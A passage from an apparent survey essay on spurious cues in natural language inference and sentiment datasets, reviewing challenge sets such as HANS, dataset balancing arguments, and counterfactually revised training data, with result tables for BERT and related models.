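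The other set covered verbs like "lend" and "bake", which allow both "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". A promise to lend Italy some land entails a promise to lend some land to Italy, but not a promise to lend Italy. At first BERT labeled nearly every pair as entailment, so it got almost all the entailed pairs right but only 2% of the contradictions. Training on up to 4,000 examples raised its accuracy on contradictions to about 90%.

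BERT generalized well here to verbs that the added examples didn't include. But it did worse on long, complex sentences after training on short, simple ones than after training on complex ones. A small set can therefore fix more than the cases it contains, and how much more depends on how the test examples differ from the training examples.

Richardson, Hu and colleagues had more success with BERT in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (2019). They generated six sets of pairs about basic logic and two about replacing a word with a more general or more specific one. For example, "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced". With up to 3,000 training examples per set, BERT's average accuracy rose from 47% to 98% on the logic sets and from 63% to 98% on the other two. It lost only 1.3 points on MNLI.

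The loss is small partly because of how Richardson and colleagues chose the training settings. They tried many and kept those with the best average score across the new task and the original one, whereas Liu and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the best challenge score. The loss also depended on the model, since ESIM lost 5.9 points and the decomposable attention model lost 6.7 even when settings were chosen by average score. Inoculation therefore does not have to damage performance on the original task.

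The logic tests used names of people and places that were absent from the training examples, so BERT had not just memorised the names. But the test sentences came from the same templates as the training examples, and Richardson and colleagues leave open whether what BERT learned extends beyond them. In a separate experiment, they trained models only on these generated sets. The models mastered nearly all of the sets, yet scored below chance on ordinary inference benchmarks and even on a hand-written test of many of the same logical phenomena. Because these models were not trained on any ordinary inference data, the result is only weak evidence about the effect of adding generated examples to MNLI.

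### Retraining on most of HANS

McCoy and colleagues added generated examples to MNLI that used all thirty sentence patterns in HANS but none of its actual examples. The set was not small, with 30,000 examples, or about 8% of MNLI's size. About half were counterexamples, compared with the 261 that MNLI already had. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score was essentially unchanged, at 84.4% against 84.1%. The decomposable attention model lost about six points on MNLI and still failed many HANS pairs that depend on word order.

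BERT might have memorised the thirty patterns. To check, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each leaving a different six patterns out of the training data and testing the model on those six. On the withheld patterns, BERT's average accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 12% without augmentation to 56%, but its accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 73%. Accuracy across both labels rose from 55% to 64%, about a fifth of the gain achieved when training included every pattern, which raised accuracy to 100%.

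The averages combine sharply different results. For the constructions below, McCoy and colleagues withheld both the entailed and the non-entailed patterns from BERT's training data.

| Withheld construction | Non-entailed: MNLI only | Non-entailed: other patterns added | Entailed: MNLI only | Entailed: other patterns added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverb at the start ("probably" or "certainly") | 8% | 84% | 100% | 96% |
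| Prepositional phrase, overlap cases | 25% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause, overlap cases | 18% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
| Two clauses joined by "or" or "and" | 1% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Clause after a verb ("said" or "remembered") | 22% | 98% | 99% | 43% |
| Clause after a word like "unless" or "because" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| Main clause beside such a clause | 0% | 17% | 100% | 97% |

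The adverbs are the best example of transfer. BERT had to distinguish "Probably the artists saw the authors" from "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager", although the added data had no examples of this kind. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training on the other patterns stopped BERT from treating every clause in the premise as entailed, so it relied on the adverb's meaning. The first three rows fit the view that the model has learned more than it uses.

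For "unless" and "because", BERT learned only to reject. "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" entails "The banker ran", and BERT always accepted such pairs before augmentation but rejected 97% of them afterwards. Testing only the non-entailed cases would have made this look like a complete success.

BERT could also learn a false rule when the training data included one pattern but not its counterpart. When the data included non-entailed passives but no entailed ones, BERT's accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues think it had learned to treat every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment. With only entailed passives in the training data, BERT got none of the non-entailed ones right, as before augmentation. When the data included entailed pairs with a conjunction but no non-entailed ones, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell from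 39% to 8%, so adding thousands of counterexamples of other kinds had made this failure worse.

However, BERT got every withheld subject-object swap right, up from none. Most of these percentages are uncertain because they come from one run each, and BERT's results on HANS vary greatly from run to run. The experiments support the claim that transfer is unreliable, but not the stronger claim that a set fixes nothing beyond its contents.

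McCoy and colleagues also tested the fully augmented model on comparisons that Dasgupta and colleagues published in 2018. For example, if one animal is not nastier than another, it doesn't follow that the second is not nastier than the first. HANS has no comparatives, and its vocabulary is different. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Its accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 100%, so the gain didn't come from rejecting entailment indiscriminately. McCoy and colleagues suggest that short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short, which matches what Rozen and colleagues found about complex syntax.

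### When every word is a possible cue

These experiments test a handful of constructions. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) makes a more general argument. It assumes that in a language understanding task, no single feature, such as the presence of a particular word, should give any information about the label. With two labels, this means that *p*(*y* | *x*<sub>i</sub>) = ½ for every feature *x*<sub>i</sub>. The paper calls a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

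Gardner and colleagues use the word "amazing" as an example. Film reviews that contain it are usually positive, but it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the correlation helps if the aim is just to sort reviews, but object to it when the aim is to build or test a system that understands how language expresses opinions.

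People who write or select examples will rarely produce such balance. Gardner and colleagues model this by imagining a person who draws examples from a balanced source. Whenever word *i* appears with label 0, the person discards the example with probability *r*<sub>i</sub> and draws again. Half of the draws with the word have label 1, and all of these survive. The other half have label 0, and a fraction 1 − *r*<sub>i</sub> of these survives. The share of surviving examples with label 1 is therefore

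*p*(*y* = 1 | *x*<sub>i</sub> = 1) = 1 / (2 − *r*<sub>i</sub>).

If no examples are discarded, the share is one half. Discarding half of the unwanted examples raises it to two thirds, and discarding all of them raises it to one. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't change the share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

The statistical test compares a word's observed share *p̂* for some label with the share *p*<sub>0</sub> expected by chance, given that the word occurs *n* times:

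*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/*n*).

SNLI has three labels, so *p*<sub>0</sub> is one third. Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold because they tested 28,000 words at once. By this formula, a word that occurs 100 times counts as a cue if about 57% of its occurrences go with one label, but about 36% is enough for a word that occurs 10,000 times.

A great many words in SNLI pass this threshold, including "nobody" and common words that few people would suspect. "For" and "to" appear in neutral pairs more often than chance predicts, and "there" and "near" appear more often in entailed ones.

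Models pick up some of these associations. Gardner and colleagues tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, after fine-tuning on SNLI. They gave it single words instead of sentence pairs. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most associated words. The researchers acknowledge that such unnatural inputs may not show how a model uses the words in context.

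This supports the claim that there are too many cues to target one by one. Counterexamples to "nobody" leave thousands of other words still correlated with labels. But statistical significance is a poor measure of how much a cue misleads a model. A common word that appears with one label 36% of the time instead of 33% can't mislead a model much on its own, and correcting a few strong cues may help more than correcting hundreds of weak ones.

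### When editing an example removes a cue

Gardner and colleagues also worked out when editing existing examples removes a cue. Someone picks an example at random, changes the text and labels the result. For a word *i* in the edited text, let *e*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the edit introduced it, and *s*<sub>i</sub> the probability that the edit changed the label. If all these quantities are independent, the edited examples are balanced for word *i* exactly when

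*r*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>i</sub>)(1 − 2*s*<sub>i</sub>) = 0.

So either there was no bias to begin with, every occurrence of the word is new, or the label changes half the time. Only the last is a practical aim for an editor.

Two existing sets of edits are consistent with this result. In a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, edits changed the label a little under half the time for a typical word, and almost no words in the edited questions were still detectable cues. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews still had cues, much like the originals.

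Edits that always reverse the label can still be useful, because the result describes only the edited examples on their own. Suppose that two thirds of the original reviews containing a certain word are positive. If each of these reviews is edited to reverse its label but keep the word, one third of the edited reviews are positive, and the word is equally common in positive and negative reviews across the combined training set. This doesn't balance words that the edits add or remove, so those words can become new cues.

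Gardner and colleagues say the independence assumptions are unrealistic for human edits. They offer the result as a guideline for collecting data and advise continuing to measure which words have become cues.

### The argument against balancing

Suppose that someone did balance every word. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that cues would remain, because combinations of words can mislead a model just as single words can. They give this miniature training set for sentiment:

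| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can get every example right by memorising the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good", and can only guess at "good" alone. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words too, and then longer combinations for the same reason.

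Their next premise is that this process eventually destroys what the model should learn. In the exclusive-or function, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so it depends on both inputs together and neither predicts it alone. Balancing the pairs would mean adding each one again with the opposite answer, leaving nothing to learn. The same happens to a text corpus if one balances every combination up to the length of its longest document.

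Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a point in between where a dataset has no misleading cues but still has enough information, and whether any balancing method could find it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such a dataset would be desirable. People rarely state all the relevant context, so readers fall back on defaults. Someone who asks who the president is, without giving a date, normally means the current one, and a person who receives a gift is probably pleased. Balancing away these associations would leave a model with no defaults to use when context is missing. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

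The experiments support some of these premises better than others. The number-range result fits the claim about combinations well, since BERT apparently learned which pairs of numbers went with which answer instead of how to compare them. The false rule about passives fits it less directly, because the cue was a single grammatical property that the augmentation set itself had paired with only one label. None of the experiments test the premise about defaults, and the premise about destroying all information describes a limit that no small augmentation set comes near.

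The argument shows that balancing can't remove every cue. Removing a particular cue may still be useful, and Schwartz and Stanovsky grant that balancing can reduce some cues and improve generalisation. One alternative they propose is to collect more examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor. A negative review that says "not amazing" is a counterexample to the cue "amazing", so this proposal is closer to adding counterexamples than their title suggests.

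Another proposal is to let models decline to answer. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on film reviews, classified "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" as positive with 99.99% confidence, though the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant. Schwartz and Stanovsky hypothesise that a model allowed to abstain would depend less on words like "great". They also suggest replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples or none, so that a model is exposed to fewer of the annotators' habits.

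### Eisenstein's reply: not every cue is a fault

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that correlations between words and labels don't all have the same status. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but it's hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as an insult. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label.

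A small artificial grammar shows how each kind of correlation arises. Every sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. The subject is pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how strongly the subject correlates with sentiment. A sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, and a sentence about sushi is positive with probability (1 − α)/2.

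Two more probabilities control negation. A positive sentence is direct ("was delicious") with probability β₊ and otherwise negated ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence is direct ("was disappointing") with probability β₋ and otherwise negated ("wasn't delicious"). Each part of the sentence then gives no information about the label under the following conditions.

| Part of the sentence | Uninformative when | Does changing it affect the label? |
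|---|---|---|
| Subject | α = 0 | No |
| Negation | β₊ = β₋ | Yes |
| Adjective | β₊ = 1 − β₋ | Yes |

All three hold only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = ½, so that writers negate half of their sentences. If they negate one in ten and the two sentiments are equally common, 90% of the sentences containing "delicious" are positive. This correlation arises because people tend to say directly what they think, not because anyone introduced a bias. A grammar of realistic size would need many more such coincidences, so Eisenstein expects words to correlate with labels in all but very rare cases.

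A feature can also affect the label without being informative alone. When all the values are balanced, neither negation nor the adjective predicts the sentiment alone, but changing either one reverses it. We therefore can't tell which correlations are spurious just by counting words and labels. We also need knowledge of the task, such as that actors' names shouldn't affect whether a review is favourable.

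Not all of the thousands of words that pass Gardner and colleagues' test are therefore faults to repair, which weakens the argument based on the number of such words. A small set that targets "horror" or an actor's name hasn't failed if "delicious" stays informative. The best targets are words that correlate with the label in the training data but can be changed without changing the label.

Negation words in SNLI helped to start this line of research, but Eisenstein concedes that neither criterion explains why they are a worse cue than adjectives. In the toy grammar, the label depends on both kinds of word.

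### Cues that the model still needs

Word overlap and negation affect the label but don't determine it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that changing the feature would change the label, given an example that has both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label. An actor's name in a review scores low on both. Word overlap scores high on necessity for entailment, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually breaks the inference, but it isn't sufficient.

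Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MNLI pairs in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words, with equal numbers of each label so that overlap no longer predicted the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with less than 20% overlap, particularly the entailed ones. In a parallel experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly differed between pairs with and without the marks.

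They attribute this to the different knowledge that entailment requires in the two overlap groups. A high-overlap pair may require only the knowledge that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap pair may require the knowledge that northern Canada is cold. Balancing the labels removes the correlation between overlap and the label but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The experiment is harsher than ordinary augmentation, though, because it removed all the low-overlap pairs from training.

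Joshi and colleagues also question how much of the failure on HANS is due to overlap. BERT got only 13% of non-entailed HANS pairs right, but 83% of non-entailed MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap. The larger RoBERTa model got 56% and 94%. They point out that HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably". Their MNLI pairs are probably also easier because up to a fifth of the hypothesis can be new words, one of which may reveal the answer. Even so, a gap this large suggests that HANS-like examples help partly by teaching unfamiliar constructions, and that gain may not carry over to constructions the set leaves out.

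## Revising examples by hand, and whether it beats ordinary data

Templates and automatic transformations help only with heuristics that somebody has already noticed. If a corpus has thousands of misleading cues, as Gardner and colleagues argue, nobody will ever build an augmentation set for most of them. Kaushik and colleagues tried to break many cues at once, including unnoticed ones, by having people revise examples so that a different label became correct. Their method helps sentiment classifiers classify reviews from other websites. But for language inference, an equal number of ordinary examples has worked about as well, so it is doubtful that the revisions are worth the expense.

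### What makes a cue spurious

Kaushik and colleagues take their definition of a spurious feature from the study of causation, where two things can be correlated because one affects the other or because something else affects both. They call a feature spurious if changing it would not change the correct label, a definition similar to Eisenstein's later idea of counterfactual invariance. In a film review, changing the film from a horror to a romance does not change the reviewer's verdict, but changing "captivating" to "mind numbing" reverses it.

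An edit that changes only what the new label requires should alter only target features. The seed example and its revision then share their spurious features but have different labels, so those features no longer predict the label in the combined data. The editor doesn't need to know which features they are.

### What the workers did

Kaushik and colleagues set aside the longest fifth of a collection of IMDb film reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest. Two Mechanical Turk workers revised each review to fit the opposite label with as few changes as possible. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revisions and kept one per review at random, which left 1,707 reviews with revisions for training and 488 for testing.

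One worker changed "The world of Atlantis, hidden beneath the earth's core, is fantastic" to say that this world "is supposed to be fantastic". Another put sarcastic quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" in a description of a film's view.

For inference, the seeds were 1,750 training pairs from SNLI. Workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels while leaving the premise alone. In a separate task they revised the premise and left the hypothesis alone. Each seed example therefore had four revisions, of which these are typical:

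| Part revised | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise | The man has no glasses | Contradiction |
| Hypothesis | Same as above | The man wears glasses | Entailment |
| Hypothesis | Same as above | The man wears bifocals | Neutral |
| None | A woman is cutting something with scissors | A woman uses a tool | Entailment |
| Premise | A woman is reading something about scissors | A woman uses a tool | Contradiction |

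Three other workers checked each new pair. After discarding about 9% of the data, Kaushik and colleagues had 6,664 revised training pairs, half with a new premise and half with a new hypothesis. With the seed pairs, the training set has about 8,300 pairs.

In pilot studies, workers spent about five minutes on each review and four on each revised sentence. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and the whole study cost $10,778.

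Two workers revising the same review often changed different words. Both changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, and only 16% in the longest reviews. Usually more than one small edit can reverse a review's label, so a single revision may leave some target features untouched.

### Results on film reviews

One of the models was a Bi-LSTM, an older architecture that processes text in both directions. It had no pre-training. After training on 1,707 original reviews, it classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of revised ones, little better than guessing. Training on both the originals and the revisions raised these figures to 81.7% and 92.0%. The table compares it with BERT, using rounded percentages.

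| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original | Bi-LSTM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79 | 56 | 87 | 82 |
| 1,700 revised | 63 | 89 | 80 | 91 |
| 1,700 of each | 82 | 92 | 89 | 95 |
| 3,400 original | 80 | 60 | 90 | 86 |
| 19,000 original | 86 | 68 | 93 | 88 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 89 | 80 | 93 | 94 |

The larger training set doesn't explain the extra accuracy on revised reviews, because training on 3,400 original reviews helped much less. BERT had less to gain because it already got 82% of the revised reviews right. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pre-training text may have lacked some of the spurious patterns in the film reviews.

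But the revised test reviews came from the same workers and instructions as the revised training reviews, so any model trained on revisions has an advantage on them. BERT could tell an original review from a revised one 77% of the time. A model that can do this could score well on both kinds by treating "horror" as a bad sign in original reviews and a good sign in revised ones, while still relying on the cue. Because of this problem, which Kaushik and colleagues raise themselves, text from other sources makes a better test.

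They also measured how well the unedited text predicts the label. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, trained models on the rest and tested them on complete original reviews. The remaining text is compatible with either label, so these models should do no better than chance if the edits covered every target feature and no spurious cues remained. A linear classifier reached 58% accuracy and the Bi-LSTM 60%, but BERT only 49%. The remaining text evidently contains some weak cues, though a few of them may be target features that the editors didn't need to change.

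### Results on language inference

The results for BERT on sentence pairs are less one-sided. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Training pairs | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | All revised pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 49.6 |
| 6,600 revised | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 | 66.2 |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
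| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 64.3 |

A model trained on 8,300 mixed examples scored 67.1% on revised pairs, compared with 64.3% for a model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples. On original pairs, the model trained on mixed examples scored 73.5%, compared with 90.4% for the model trained on the larger ordinary set. It also scored about four points lower on original pairs than a model trained on 8,300 ordinary examples.

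The mixed set's lead over the 500,000 ordinary examples comes entirely from pairs with revised premises. Where workers revised the hypothesis, training on the larger ordinary set gave better results, 74.3% to 69.6%. When the premise is revised, the hypothesis stays the same but the label changes, so a cue in the hypothesis alone, such as "nobody", tends to point to a label that is now wrong. These pairs are in effect a challenge set for heuristics that ignore the premise.

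Results from a Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses confirm this. Trained on 500,000 original pairs, it got 69% of original pairs right but only 15% of those with revised premises, far below the 35% it could have reached by always choosing the most common label. Trained on the 8,300 mixed examples, it got 44% of the original pairs and 26% of those with revised premises right. Revision therefore weakened the cues in hypotheses. These experiments didn't test inference on text from other sources, so they don't show whether this makes a model better at inference in general.

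### Reviews from other websites

For sentiment, Kaushik and colleagues did test out of domain, on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews of businesses. They compared training on 3,400 film reviews, a mix of originals and hand-revised versions, with training on 3,400 originals. The mixed set did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five models and was less than a point worse in the other.

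Those test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative texts. In a follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, balanced the labels and compared mixed and original training sets again. The mixed set won all 12 comparisons across four models. The results for BERT, in per cent, were:

| Test set | First study: original | First study: mixed | Balanced labels: original | Balanced labels: mixed |
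|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

Some gains shrank, such as the Amazon gain for Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, which fell from 16 points to 4. But the effect is consistently positive, and it can't come from having more examples because the training sets were equal in size. *CREST* (2023) also reports that human revisions improved another model on every out-of-domain sentiment set it used.

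### Why revision might work

The follow-up offers a small mathematical model of what revision does. A background variable *z* affects both a target feature *x*<sub>1</sub> and a spurious feature *x*<sub>2</sub>, but only the target feature affects the label *y*:

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *bz* + noise, *x*<sub>2</sub> = *cz* + noise, *y* = *ax*<sub>1</sub> + noise.

The spurious feature correlates with the label because both depend on *z*. But a linear regression on the two features gives the spurious one a weight of zero, because it adds no information about the label beyond what *x*<sub>1</sub> provides.

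This changes if the model sees *x*<sub>1</sub> with some measurement error. Let *s* be the variance of the error, *V* the variance of *x*<sub>2</sub>, and *K* the covariance of the two features, which measures how far they vary together. Let *D* be the product of the features' variances, without the error, minus *K*². The weights are then

*w*<sub>1</sub> = *aD* / (*D* + *sV*) and *w*<sub>2</sub> = *asK* / (*D* + *sV*).

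Suppose that *a*, *b*, *c* and the variances of *z* and the noise terms all equal 1. Then *V* = 2, *K* = 1 and *D* = 3. Without error, the weights are 1 and 0. With an error variance of 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, so the regression relies partly on the spurious feature as a substitute for the feature measured with error. As the error grows, the weights approach 0 and 0.5.

An editor who reverses the sentiment sets *x*<sub>1</sub> without regard to *z*. This makes *K* zero, so *w*<sub>2</sub> is zero however large the measurement error is. The words of a review are not measured with error, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents opinions imperfectly, and that this has an effect similar to measurement error. They call the analysis speculative.

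It does make a testable prediction. If edited passages contain the target features, replacing their words with random ones should make a model rely more on spurious features and do worse on other websites. Random words elsewhere should do less harm there, or even help. Kaushik and colleagues replaced all the words of one kind or the other in the training reviews and retrained their models. Accuracy changed by the following number of points:

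| Model | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Edited passages | −11 | −29 |
| Linear classifier | Everything else | −10 | +2 |
| BERT | Edited passages | −18 | −31 |
| BERT | Everything else | −16 | −14 |

The linear classifier behaves as predicted. Both kinds of noise harmed it about equally on film reviews, so the unedited text was useful there, but it wasn't useful on Yelp. For BERT, only the predicted comparison between the two kinds of noise holds, because noise in the unedited text harmed it on Yelp too.

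A similar test on inference used words that annotators had highlighted as important. Replacing those words lowered BERT's score on MNLI by 22 to 25 points, compared with about 5 for the other words. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose pairs with at least ten highlighted words. Many of these pairs had more highlighted words than other words, so replacing the highlighted ones changed more of the text.

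Spurious features can still predict labels on new text. Kaushik and colleagues note that links between genre and sentiment in book reviews might hold for audiobooks, though not for kitchen appliances. The benefit of revising examples should therefore depend on how much less reliable the old cues are in the new text.

### Sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, repeated the sentiment comparison and extended it to detecting sexism and hate speech. They kept the size of each training set fixed and replaced half of the original examples with revisions (a quarter for sexism). The scores below are BERT's macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the cases of each label with fewer false alarms.

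| Task | Same source: originals | Same source: with revisions | Other source: originals | Other source: with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

In each task, the revisions lowered accuracy somewhat on familiar text and raised it somewhat on unfamiliar text, as one would expect if models stopped relying on cues that worked only in the original source. Each task had only one out-of-domain test. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) used several for sexism and hate speech, again with training sets of equal size, and human revisions helped RoBERTa on nearly all of them. The paper also found that ChatGPT, prompted with a few examples, often beat the fine-tuned classifiers, although it did poorly on a recent dataset that it was less likely to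 have seen in training.

The average scores hide a problem with harmless posts that mention women or minorities. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested BERT on posts from another source that contain gender or identity words, and on HateCheck, a set of test sentences designed to be hard for hate-speech detectors.

| Test | Training data | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
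|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | Originals | 16% | 64% |
| Sexism, posts with gender words | With revisions | 37% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Originals | 32% | 57% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | With revisions | 49% | 41% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | Originals | 36% | 44% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | With revisions | 43% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Originals | 24% | 35% |
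| Hate speech, HateCheck | With revisions | 8% | 13% |

In three of the four tests, the model trained with revisions caught more harmful posts but also flagged more harmless ones. For sexism on HateCheck, its accuracy averaged over the two labels stayed at about 55%, so the revisions only replaced one kind of error with the other. Flagging harmless posts matters in practice because they can include people's accounts of abuse they have suffered.

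The way people revised the sexism data probably contributed. Workers turned sexist posts into harmless ones but never the reverse, and 79% of the revisions changed a gender word. In one, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". The gender word then appears only in the sexist version, which makes it a stronger sign of sexism. Gardner and colleagues warn of the same problem with words that edits add or remove.

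Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception, with both error rates much lower. More than half of the hate-speech revisions changed an emotional word, and Sen and colleagues think this taught the model to recognise harmless sentences that express affection for a minority. The edits people choose therefore affect which errors a model makes, even when all the revisions follow the same basic instruction.

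### An equal number of ordinary inference pairs

Kaushik and colleagues' inference results did not show whether revisions help on text from other sources. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested this in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 seeds and revisions, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 seeds alone. They drew the ordinary sample five times and trained 20 models on each dataset, with varied settings. They tested the models out of domain on 20,000 MNLI pairs.

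The revised set did no better on MNLI than the ordinary set of the same size. It did beat the seeds alone, so the revisions were useful as extra data.

On most tests of particular skills, the revised and ordinary sets again gave similar results. The clearest difference was on the negation stress test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. There, models trained on the revised set did worse than those trained on the ordinary set, and worse even than those trained on the seeds alone, without the several thousand revisions.

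Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction. Kaushik and colleagues' records give this some support. When workers turned an entailed or neutral hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often. The people who originally wrote SNLI's hypotheses seem to have had the same habit.

The models also scored below 3% on HANS, presumably on the non-entailed pairs, because a model that always followed the overlap heuristic would get the other half right. The workers' instructions did not encourage them to write sentences that reuse the premise's words in a different order. By contrast, Min and colleagues' few hundred automatic swaps greatly improved BERT's accuracy on such sentences. The two experiments used different models and very different amounts of ordinary data, so the results aren't directly comparable.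 Still, several thousand careful revisions evidently can't replace counterexamples to a known heuristic.

Huang and colleagues offer one reason why a revision might teach less than a new example. Because it repeats most of its seed, it adds little new language. They counted the distinct word sequences in each training set:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary | 8,300 seeds and revisions | 1,700 seeds |
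|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Two words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| Three words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| Four words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The revised set's language is less varied, with about 70% as many longer sequences as the ordinary set. It is hard to say how much this matters, because the experiment didn't vary diversity separately. But it makes the equal scores on MNLI somewhat more favourable to revision.

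### What an edit costs

Comparing equal numbers of edited and new examples is fair only if they cost the same to produce. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, factored that cost into the comparison. They used BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Workers changed up to four words of a question, usually to reverse the answer, and kept editing until RoBERTa had low confidence in the correct answer. They produced a dataset of 17,000 questions from about 4,000 seed questions.

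If a new question costs 1 unit and an edited one costs *r*, a group of *c* questions made from one seed costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*. A budget *b* therefore pays for

*C* = *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*)

groups. With a budget of 1,500 units and four questions per group, equal costs (*r* = 1) give 375 groups, or 1,500 questions in all. That is the same number one would get by writing every question from scratch. At *r* = 0.6 the budget stretches to about 2,140 questions, and at *r* = ⅓ to 3,000.

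When an edit cost as much as a new question, grouped edits did about as well as independent questions on two of three test sets. When an edit cost 60% as much (*r* = 0.6), Khashabi and colleagues report that models trained on the edited data were 9% more robust to small changes in a question and did 4.5% better on questions from another dataset. Much of that advantage presumably comes from having more questions for the same money. At equal cost per question, edits have a narrower use. Khashabi and colleagues point out that they can replace new examples when those are hard to get, as in languages with little data.

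The case for revision depends heavily on *r*, the cost of revising an example divided by the cost of writing a new one. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and put *r* at 0.33, but that assumes a new question would have cost $0.60, which they didn't measure.

For inference, the evidence suggests a much higher ratio, with editing taking about as long as writing from scratch. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) timed professional annotators who wrote three hypotheses for each premise. Some started from empty boxes, and others edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. All took three to four minutes per premise. Huang and colleagues cite this result to justify assuming that an edit costs as much as a new example.

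However, the annotators were not making counterfactual revisions, since they could delete the text they started with and had no label to reverse. Kaushik and colleagues' workers, who did make such revisions, took about four minutes per sentence in pilots, while Bowman and colleagues' annotators wrote three sentences in that time or less. The workers and texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that *r* for inference could be well above 1.

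Bowman and colleagues also found that removing cues doesn't necessarily make training data better. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 58% right on those written from scratch, 40% on those edited from the premise, and 45% on those edited from a similar sentence. But RoBERTa averaged 72.2 on SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks, after first training on the hypotheses written from scratch, compared with 69.6 and 70.3 after first training on the two edited sets.

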